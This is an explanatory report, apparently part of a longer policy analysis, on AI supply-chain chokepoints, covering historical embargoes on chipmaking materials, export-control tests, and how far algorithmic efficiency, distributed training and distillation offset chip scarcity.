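The other half of the argument, that losing the input stops production, assumes that other inputs can't easily replace it. If an input that accounts for 0.1 per cent of cost disappears completely and the elasticity of substitution is 1.1, the formula for a lost input gives a cost increase of only 1 per cent. The loss is ruinous only if the elasticity is extremely close to 1 or below it. A small cost share therefore doesn't make an input dangerous. Most cheap inputs, such as the paint on a server cabinet, have plenty of substitutes. Gallium is dangerous to the extent that engineers can't redesign the parts that contain it to work without it. Engineers have to judge that, because it can't be inferred from the price.

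A small cost share even helps, because buyers can afford extreme measures. If the price of the 0.1 per cent input rises a hundredfold and the product still needs the same amount, the product costs 9.9 per cent more. Most AI companies would pay that, so a new producer with very high costs could still find customers. Stockpiling is also cheap, since ten years' supply at the normal price would cost about 1 per cent of one year's production, plus storage. But if nobody prepared before the cut-off and a new refinery takes three years to build, money can't easily shorten the delay.

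These remedies cost much more for an expensive input like a lithography machine. An analyst who ranks chokepoints should therefore look for cheap inputs with low stocks and long lead times, because they pose the greatest danger and are the least expensive to safeguard.

### Separating habit from constraint in trade data

Replaceability is hard to estimate from trade statistics, even though they cover many materials at once. The data look the same whether a country buys from one supplier because it has no choice or because that supplier is slightly cheaper and nobody has had a reason to look elsewhere.

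NSDPI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (July 2025), a University of Virginia study, tried to identify which countries would be hard to replace as suppliers of materials for microelectronics. The researchers looked for exporters that had both a large effect on the worldwide flow of a material, measured by value, and an unusual pattern of exports. They reasoned that few other countries would be doing anything similar, so such an exporter would be hard to replace. An algorithm ranked the countries using network analysis and machine learning. The researchers then examined the top-ranked countries individually to assess how unusual each one's position really was and which others might take its place.

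The method picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. Some of these results are plausible, since Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and Turkey has the largest known deposits of boron. But the researchers acknowledge that their initial results understate China's importance and need further checks. This understatement is a serious failure for a ranking of microelectronics materials, given China's dominance of gallium and rare earths.

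The trade data may explain part of the problem. In April 2025, in the first paper of the same series, NSDPI matched 18 materials to the most detailed international customs codes, which have six digits, but even these are broad. Gallium shares its codes with metals such as indium and niobium. Neon, krypton and xenon fall under "rare gases", and the code for the chemicals used in photoresists also covers ordinary photographic preparations. A country could therefore have a monopoly on one material but only a modest share of the trade recorded under its code.

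Re-exports also make it harder to judge whether an input is replaceable. The April paper found that trade often looked less concentrated than the deposits, which suggests that materials pass through several countries before reaching the buyer. A buyer whose trade statistics list three suppliers may therefore depend on one mine.

In another paper in the series, from May 2025, NSDPI simulated the removal of countries from the trade network and found that, for many key materials, removing the best-connected 10 per cent was enough to break up the network. In June, NSDPI ranked countries by the shock that their removal would cause, and identified Brazil as a supplier on which both the United States and China depend heavily. These simulations are useful for finding places to investigate, but they are based on how countries traded last year, so they can't show whether buyers would find a new route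 within a month.

An unusual export pattern is only indirect evidence of a constraint. A country may specialise because it has the only suitable ore, or because a subsidy made its factory the cheapest. Better evidence comes from events that forced buyers to try something else, such as a strike, an earthquake or a sudden tax. If many of them switched and stayed with the new supplier, they had mostly been buying from the old one out of habit.

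### The American test of foreign availability

Officials have a more demanding method for single products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* are rules of the US agency that licenses sensitive exports. They let a company argue that an export control on national security grounds is pointless because the target country can get the product elsewhere. The bureau then examines whether a source outside the United States meets three conditions:

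- The product is *available in fact*, meaning that the country makes it or can obtain it from a third country.
- There is a *sufficient quantity* to make the control ineffective.
- It is of *comparable quality*, which includes its function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life.

The rules list many kinds of useful evidence. Sales receipts, shipping documents or an eyewitness account of the product in operation can show that it is available. Evidence of quantity includes serial production, inventories and unused factory capacity, while evidence of quality includes a sample, maintenance manuals, users' records and comparisons by independent laboratories. The bureau warns that one piece of evidence is usually not enough to establish any one condition.

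If the Secretary of Commerce finds that the product is available, the government normally has to lift the control or grant the licence. The president can override this for six months, and for up to twelve more, while American diplomats try to persuade the other source to stop selling. If they fail, the bureau has to remove the licence requirement.

In 2014 the bureau applied the test to plasma etchers, which use electrically charged gas to remove material from a wafer. SEMI, the trade association of chip-equipment companies, argued that China already made etchers as good as the controlled American ones. The control covered machines for features of 65 nanometres or less that also met a limit on how much the etching varied across a wafer. Bureau officials consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited a manufacturer in China and a chip factory there that was using a Chinese etcher.

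In February 2015, five months after the assessment began, a notice in the Federal Register (2015) announced that Chinese etchers met all the conditions. The control came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among many countries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that the members drop the control. In May, the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the tools eligible for an exception that lets civilian customers buy them without a licence.

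The visit to the chip factory was probably the best part of this assessment, because a customer that runs the machine every day knows how often it breaks down and has less reason than the manufacturer to praise it. But the published notice gives no production figures or test results, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

For AI policy the test has some important gaps. For a country like China, the rules define a sufficient quantity by the needs of its military. A few thousand chips might meet those needs while leaving the country far short of what it would take to train leading AI models. The definition of quality largely excludes substitute techniques, since a comparable product has to have a similar technological approach. DUV machines with multiple exposures would not count as comparable to EUV machines, even if the chips were good enough. The test also describes the present,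 so a rival that is six months from mass production fails it just as one that is twenty years away does. (The MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment now before Congress, has its own test.)

### A checklist for DUV light sources

The light source of an advanced DUV machine is an example of how to use these pieces of evidence together. It is a laser that produces ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, usually from a mixture containing argon and fluorine. The most advanced DUV machines use *immersion*, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer that allows finer patterns. Suppose foreign companies stopped selling and servicing these lasers in China. The answers below come mainly from Tom's Hardware, and the one on solid-state lasers comes from Notebookcheck.

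| Question | Evidence for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| Who else makes it? | Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent have over 80% of the market. Beijing RSLaser is a Chinese alternative. |
| Is the alternative good enough? | RSLaser's prototype is meant for 90- and 65-nanometre machines, generations behind what immersion machines need. |
| Do customers use it in volume? | RSLaser shipped a high-power laser in 2018, but its newer 193-nanometre model is still a prototype. |
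| Would another technique work? | Chinese scientists have made a solid-state laser with the same wavelength but have yet to solve the problem of raising its power. |
| Can buyers use less? | Hardly. Without EUV, each advanced chip needs more DUV exposures. |
| How long will old equipment last? | Hundreds of machines already have lasers, but their life depends on spare parts and repairs. |
| What else does it need? | A complete machine also needs precise optics, and the factory needs a matching track and photoresist. |

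On this evidence, China could not quickly replace the lasers in its most advanced DUV machines. Old equipment would give it some time, though this is the least certain part of the assessment because nobody outside the factories knows how many spare parts they hold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a commercially viable Chinese immersion machine for seven-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038. That forecast is for the whole machine, so the laser could be ready earlier.

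Whether an input is replaceable depends on who is buying, which suppliers refuse to sell and how much time the buyer has. A Taiwanese chipmaker that lost one of the three large suppliers could turn to the other two, though it would have to qualify their lasers and wait for them to expand. If only American firms stopped selling, China could still buy from Gigaphoton, which is Japanese.

In July 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, that a state-owned company had begun to mass-produce immersion machines. This could overturn the judgement about lasers, but nobody has publicly established who made the machines' light source. If it is Chinese, and a chip factory has run it for a year with a normal yield and locally made spare parts, foreign governments have lost much of their control over this input. If the machines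 contain Japanese lasers, the chokepoint remains, one step further up the supply chain.

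## What happened when hard-to-replace inputs were cut off?

Nobody will know for certain whether China can replace foreign lasers unless foreign companies stop selling them. Past cases in which storms, wars or embargoes cut buyers off from other inputs are the best available check on judgements about what is replaceable.

### Forty-one natural disasters

The broadest evidence comes from natural disasters. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, compared the sales growth of American companies that had a supplier in a county hit by a disaster with that of companies that did not. They covered 41 hurricanes, blizzards, floods and other disasters between 1980 and 2013, each of which caused more than $1 billion of damage. They could tell who was buying from whom because listed companies in the United States have to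 name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales. They excluded suppliers within 300 miles of the customer, since the same disaster might have hit both.

A year after the disaster, customers' sales growth was 2 to 3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, compared with average growth of about 10 per cent. This effect is large given that the suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of their customers' costs. Disasters that struck a company's past or future suppliers had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the disasters were simply reducing demand.

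The researchers then separated "specific" suppliers, whose products should be hard to replace, from the rest. They did this in three ways:

| What makes a supplier specific | Loss of sales growth if a specific supplier is hit | Loss if another supplier is hit |
|---|---|---|
| It sells differentiated goods, not standard ones with a market price | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| It spends a lot on research | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
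| It has many recent patents | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |

Hard-to-replace suppliers suffered no more damage than the others, so the difference must come from the difficulty of replacing them. The difference is very clear for differentiated goods and less clear for the other two measures, which are cruder. For example, a company can hold many patents and still sell something that its rivals also make. Each dollar of sales that a supplier lost cost its customers $2.40 in sales, which they did not make up later.

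Barrot and Sauvagnat measured the damage before buyers had time to adapt, because storms arrive with little warning and the suppliers' own sales growth recovered within about a year. Embargoes can last much longer, but buyers often anticipate them.

### Japan's licences for South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan announced that its companies would need a separate licence for every shipment of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist or fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers and photoresist to print patterns on them. Fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible displays. Japan cited national security, but the announcement followed a South Korean court ruling that Japanese companies must compensate Koreans for forced labour in the 1940s.

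*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) tracked South Korea's monthly imports. In the table, 100 is the average value of imports from Japan in the 18 months before the announcement.

| Material | Japan's share of imports before | Imports from Japan, July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.6% | 192 | 110 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 44.6% | 109 | 83 |
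| Hydrogen fluoride | 42.8% | 17 | 12 |

Imports rose most for the material that was hardest for South Korea to get elsewhere. Kim explains this with a model in which a company can either stockpile or change supplier. If Japan sells nearly all of a material, the company stockpiles it while it still can. If there are good alternatives, the extra paperwork and uncertainty are enough to make the company switch. The model reproduces the pattern even if all three materials are assumed to be equally easy to replace, so Japan's initial share explains much of the difference.

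Buyers did not reduce their hydrogen fluoride purchases entirely by choice, however. Kim writes that Japan never enforced any restrictions, but it withheld approval for exports of the liquid form until November 2019. The delay also hurt Japanese companies. Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports* reports that operating profit at one producer, Stella Chemifa, fell by 88 per cent in the third quarter of 2019.

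South Korea was mass-producing hydrogen fluoride within a year, although experts had doubted that it could make the materials itself. A Citigroup analyst told the Taipei Times (2019) that Japan's accumulated experience was "just too big for new players". According to Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, the Korean company Soulbrain completed a plant for liquid hydrogen fluoride in early 2020 and reached mass production, and SK Materials was mass-producing ultra-pure hydrogen fluoride by the middle of the year. Imports from Japan recovered somewhat in 2021, and Jeong's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions* reports a Japanese newspaper's view that Korean self-sufficiency had stalled. But imports in 2022 were still 87.6 per cent below their 2018 value.

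Soulbrain was already building its plant in August 2019, so its success doesn't show that a company can go from nothing to mass production in six months.

The experts were much closer to the truth about photoresist. Samsung secured six to ten months' supply from Belgium, but the Belgian company belonged to JSR, a Japanese chemical firm. A Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, started mass production of a photoresist that South Korea had previously imported only at the end of 2022. By then, Japan's share of photoresist imports had fallen from 88 to 77 per cent, while its share of hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from 32 to 8. (These figures use different product categories from Kim's.)

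Photoresist was also a weaker test than it seems, because South Korea never had to do without Japanese photoresist. Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, point out that Japan restricted only resists for EUV lithography, a small part of what the customs figures cover. In December 2019 Japan also began to allow three-year licences for some shipments.

It isn't clear how dependent South Korea is on Japanese photoresist today. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reports that Japan supplied about 95 per cent of South Korea's photoresist in 2024, while SemiMedia (2025) puts the figure at 65.4 per cent. The two may be using different product categories. Import statistics will soon become even less informative, because the Japanese supplier JSR has begun to build a photoresist factory in South Korea, whose output won't count as an import.

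Import shares can mislead in other ways. After the announcement, the value of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from China fell by about 35 per cent. China's share of the total still rose by 20 percentage points, because imports from Japan fell even more, so the higher share doesn't show a switch to Chinese suppliers. Japan's exports to the United States nearly doubled, and Makioka and Zhang suggest that some of these exports may have gone on to South Korea.

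South Korea's chip factories kept running, but adjusting raised its companies' costs. A trade economist told Asia Economy that the companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for what would otherwise have cost 100. They also remained dependent on Japan for newer materials. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) reports that one Japanese company, Namics, supplies almost all the underfill that SK Hynix needs to fill the gaps between stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory. South Korea also became more reliant on China for five of six key chipmaking raw materials in 2023, according to The Korea Times (2024).

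### China's rare earths, 2010

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, catalysts and polishing powders. China had over 90 per cent of the world's supply when it stopped exports to Japan in September 2010, during a dispute over islands that both countries claim (Vekasi 2018, *Politics, Markets, and Rare Commodities*). The Chinese government denied imposing an embargo, and shipments resumed after about two months. China had also cut its export quotas for all countries by about 40 per cent that summer, and these restrictions lasted until 2015.

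Prices of some rare earths rose by as much as 4,500 per cent but soon fell. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, an article in a free-market newsletter, attributes the fall partly to smuggling, since Beijing couldn't police thousands of small miners. Oil refineries temporarily switched to other catalysts, and magnet makers found ways to use less rare earth material. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* treats the embargo as close to a best case for sanctions to work, but concludes that such adjustments kept the cost to Japan low.

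The restrictions also led to more research. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compared industries outside China that used a lot of rare earths with those that used few. The heavier users had more rare-earth innovation and higher exports. NDTV's *Harvard Study Says China's Rare Earth Restrictions Drive Innovation Abroad* gives the difference in patents as 7.4 per cent. In the paper's model, the new technology makes up for the economic losses from the restrictions in the long run, but it would have done little to help a manufacturer without magnets in 2010.

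Many people concluded that rare earths had failed as a weapon. Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* contrasts the outcome with a warning from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit office, that rebuilding an American supply chain could take up to 15 years. The warning looked alarmist after four years.

The supply of rare earths looks much better now, although China still did about 90 per cent of the world's processing in 2024. Japan reduced its dependence on China from roughly 90 to 60 per cent, partly by financing the Australian producer Lynas. Cheap supplies ended the crisis, but the fall in prices also bankrupted Molycorp in 2015. Molycorp had reopened the main American mine during the boom and was supposed to prevent another crisis. The mine later restarted under a new owner and for years sent its ore to China for processing.

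Redesigning products has slowly reduced the amount of rare earth they need. Akimitsu reports that products now use nearly 30 per cent less per unit than in 2010, or a little over 2 per cent less each year. Hardly any users have given up rare earths. Magnets without them have about a tenth of the strength, and recyclers recover less than 5 per cent of old magnets.

### Ukrainian neon, 2022

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Reuters estimated that two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's invasion. Cryoin stopped production on 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began, and Ingas had stopped too by 11 March. Prices rose sharply, but no major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon.

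The price of neon had risen about sevenfold when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and afterwards many chipmakers built up stocks, found additional suppliers or adjusted their lasers to use less gas. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the stocks gave them time while other producers expanded. The Korean steelmaker POSCO had opened a neon plant shortly before the invasion, and by October SK Hynix was getting about 40 per cent of its neon from Korean sources. Chinese producers filled much of the rest of the gap, which left some buyers exposed to a different political risk.

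Lost supplies of neon are relatively easy to replace. Any large steelworks with an air-separation plant can collect the gas from the air, and the purified gas is the same whoever makes it. Demand for chips also fell in the second half of 2022, which made the remaining supply go further.

### Minerals as a reply to chip controls

China has used minerals most deliberately since 2023, often soon after an American measure:

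| American measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022: controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | July 2023: export licences for gallium and germanium |
| 2 December 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 more companies | 3 December 2024: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| Early April 2025: much higher tariffs | Early April 2025: export licences for seven rare earths |
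| 29 September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of restricted companies | 9 October 2025: more rare earths, and some foreign products that contain Chinese ones |

Kim describes China's 2023 export licence requirements as a response to the American chip controls. China's December 2024 restrictions came one day after new American controls, so it is hard to doubt that they had the same motive. The April 2025 restrictions were mainly a response to tariffs. The October 2025 rules were the most directly related to AI, because they would have required case-by-case review of exports of rare earths for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses.

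The April 2025 licences caused more immediate disruption than the 2010 embargo. Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for a week in May because it was short of magnets. The price of gallium outside China rose steeply after the 2024 ban. Some banned material still reached the United States. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were arriving through Thailand and Mexico.

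New gallium suppliers have been slow to appear. China's share of production rose from about 97 per cent in 2020 to 99 per cent in 2025, so two years of controls did not reduce it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing flows of bauxite and zinc ore could yield five times as much gallium as the world now produces, so raw material is not the obstacle. But if a company builds a recovery plant, Chinese producers could cut their prices until the company fails. Akimitsu therefore argues that investors need a guaranteed buyer as well as a supply of ore.

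The pressure did get results. In November 2025, after the two presidents met, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. China suspended its October rules and the December 2024 ban, but kept the April 2025 licence requirements. The United States kept its main controls on chips and tools.

IFP, an American think tank, had warned against this kind of exchange, arguing that concessions on export controls would encourage China to escalate again to win more. But the United States had no quick replacement for the minerals, and a truce gave it time to develop one. China's next moves will be better evidence for either view than the truce itself.

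China has so far kept the option of reimposing its export controls. In November 2026, while negotiating a wider trade deal, it extended the suspension of the rare-earth rules only until 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban now runs until 27 January (Wang, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on supplying American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

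Short extensions help a country keep its leverage, because an actual cut-off gives buyers a strong reason to invest in alternatives. Even the threat of a cut-off has some of this effect. ORF America's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* describes new investment in the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia, but describes full independence as unlikely soon, especially for heavier rare earths.

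### Which chokepoints gave way?

Hydrogen fluoride is the only one of these inputs that buyers clearly replaced with a lasting domestic supply within about a year. Neon came close. South Korea's first mass-produced alternative to the imported photoresists took three and a half years. Rare-earth processing is about as concentrated as it was in 2010, and gallium production is more concentrated than it was before the controls.

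Stocks helped most in the first weeks, and rerouted or smuggled goods helped most in the following months. Large new suppliers appeared within a year only where somebody had started building before the crisis, as Soulbrain and POSCO had. An analyst assessing a chokepoint should therefore look for plants already under construction. Redesign eventually saved a lot of material, but far too slowly to help in an emergency.

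These cases probably make replacement look easier than it would be in a determined embargo. Japan kept granting licences, and China's complete halt in 2010 lasted about two months, so buyers never had to manage for years without the supplier. The evidence also tends to miss cases where a chokepoint works, because if a government gives in to a threat before supplies stop, there is no shortage for economists to measure.

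This history is hard to apply to AI mainly because all these inputs are materials. Buyers can test a new gas or chemical in the machines they already have. To replace an EUV machine, a country has to reproduce the optics, light source and many other parts, some of which come from a single company. But losing a machine supplier is easier to handle in the first months, because a factory can keep using the machines it owns, while a factory that runs out of neon has to stop its lasers. An embargo on materials therefore does most of its damage early, before buyers find another source, while an embargo on machines does most of its damage later, as old machines wear out and rivals move on to better ones.

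## How far can better algorithms make up for scarce chips?

Losing access to new chips matters less if developers keep learning to do more with the chips they have. *Algorithmic efficiency* improves when a better method reaches the same result with less compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish it from the price of hardware, which determines how much compute a developer gets for its money, while algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model that compute produces.

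Training a model to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The compute that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years, and the compute needed for this task was halving about every nine months. Over four years, those rates give a fourfold saving from hardware and a 40-fold saving from algorithms. Multiplied together, they give a 160-fold saving, close to the actual 200-fold fall in cost.

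### How fast does the compute for training fall?

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers even tenfold possible. The highest estimate is 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation.)

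These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's analyst drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and included the training that follows pretraining. This "catch-up" rate measures how little compute a follower needs to repeat what a leader has already done. A follower that trained on the leader's outputs looks very efficient because its total leaves out the leader's compute.

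Comparisons between individual models can also be very misleading. If a new model needs a fifth of the compute of a similar one released a month earlier, efficiency appears to improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale of capability, warns of this error. Its direct estimates of the yearly gain in capability with compute held fixed ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on that scale.

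The rate of algorithmic progress may not be the same for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the whole period. They removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

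Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more in larger training runs. Two of them could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. This conclusion relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments. If it is right, developers with few chips have gained much less from better algorithms than the usual threefold figure suggests.

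### Why prices have fallen faster

Running a finished model also takes chips, and the prices charged for it are public. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a September article from Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

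The price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers. Part of the 13-fold fall would then come from competition, without reducing the number of chips needed.

Roodman and Bye's comparison with other technologies gives a rough idea of how much of the fall is due to hardware, though they don't divide it by cause. They estimate that the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. In compound terms, compute therefore became about $13^{1/6} \approx 1.5$ times cheaper each year. The remaining factor of about 8.5 covers better algorithms, smaller models and lower profit margins.

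Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To try to isolate the effect of better algorithms, they then looked only at open-weight models, where competition among providers should keep profit margins low, and removed the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year.

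That figure includes smaller models. The researchers define algorithmic progress broadly, to include better training data, small models that learn from larger ones, and models that use only part of their network for each token. Their data don't show how much each contributed.

Cheaper answers haven't reduced the industry's need for chips. The same study found that the cost of running the best models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and spent longer reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu's quality adjustment is fragile, because leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual rate by two-thirds.

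In the fixed-proportions model, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a particular task. So far, AI companies have used the savings to attempt harder tasks. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, even as efficiency has improved.

### Followers catch up while leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model, which also helps the developers with the largest budgets.

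Suppose a new capability requires a training run of 1e26 FLOP. If an H100 delivers 4e14 FLOP a second in practice, this takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. A leading developer can afford that, while a smaller one can afford a hundredth, or about 290 H100s for the same period. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the smaller developer reaches the capability when $3^t = 100$:

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2\ \text{years}$$

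| Years passed | FLOP needed for the capability | What the leader's 1e26 FLOP is worth with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1e26 | 1e26 |
| 1 | 3.3e25 | 3e26 |
| 2 | 1.1e25 | 9e26 |
| 3 | 3.7e24 | 2.7e27 |
| 4.2 | 1e24 | 1e28 |

By the time the smaller developer can train a model that would have taken 1e26 FLOP at the start, the leader can train one that would have taken 1e28 FLOP, so it is still a hundred times ahead. If the leader also increased its compute fivefold a year, it would be about 85,000 times ahead.

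The date depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. At twofold a year, the smaller developer needs 6.6 years. At sixfold it needs 2.6 years, and at 60-fold, MIRI's highest estimate, 1.1 years. The example also assumes that both developers benefit equally from new methods. Leading companies now publish few of theirs, which delays followers. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a developer with 290 chips would wait even longer.

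A huge lead in compute may matter little if performance on a task has a limit. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly mattered and others could catch up. But in competitive fields such as financial trading, even a slightly better model can bring most of the rewards.

Dangerous capabilities also tend to reach the largest developers first, which gives governments time to prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This period may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if progress continues, developers will be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and any legal threshold based on compute would have to keep falling. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a model.

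### Could researchers replace the missing chips?

Researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a chip shortage can also slow the search for ways around it. The size of the slowdown depends on whether extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments. They might choose experiments more carefully or learn enough from small ones, but testing some ideas may require very large runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations in all, each for one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted strongly towards compute. The basic equation is

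$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their wage, $r$ is the price of compute and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

But leading models grew enormously during those years, and realistic experiments may have to grow with them. The researchers therefore ran a second version that counts experiments close to the size of a leading model, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs must be used in fixed proportions.

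Suppose compute and labour contribute equally to a laboratory's research, and the laboratory then loses half of its research compute. It could keep up its rate of research by hiring 62 per cent more researchers if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 2.58, but hiring would not help if the elasticity were zero.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. If the basic estimate were right, accounting for the size of leading models shouldn't have changed the answer, but doing so changed it completely. The second estimate has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant at every company, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

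How far algorithms can make up for scarce chips matters more as AI systems take over research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can then find still better algorithms. This feedback loop could accelerate progress without any new chips if labour can substitute for experiments and new ideas don't become too hard to find. If labour can't substitute for experiments, the AI researchers will have to wait for experiments to finish. AI researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply must divide it between the researchers and their experiments.

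Later work has mostly refined the theory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that a shortage of compute for running AI researchers, or for training new models, could weaken the feedback from better AI to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same chips from enabling them to do tasks that only people could do before. In its model, all research tasks depend on one another, so extra copies help little while people still have to do some of the tasks. But the model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

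The practical evidence is still indirect. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 8 per cent of working days in spring 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. This suggests that AI is speeding up programming, but a laboratory could still lose the time it saves to waiting for chips.

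### Spreading the work over many sites

Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 relied on spreading a training run over several sites to get around power limits at any one campus. A developer can use the same method to combine chips it already has in different places.

The main difficulty is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 64 seconds. If a site needs 10 seconds to process each batch of examples and must exchange results after every one, its chips are idle 86 per cent of the time. If it processes 500 batches between exchanges, they are idle only about 1 per cent.

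Waiting so long risks letting the copies at different sites drift apart. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested DiLoCo, a method that accounts for this drift. With it, eight groups of chips trained small language models about as well as the standard method does, while communicating 500 times less.

Distributed training helps a developer whose chips and spare power are scattered across sites, but it doesn't reduce the total compute a run needs. A run that takes 29,000 H100s on one campus takes at least that many across 29 sites. Spreading out a large project could also make it harder for a government to notice.

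### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation saves a follower more compute. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer had to pay for. At $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000, while OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million training GPT-4. The follower still has to pretrain its own model, so it saves less than the difference between these figures.

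On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

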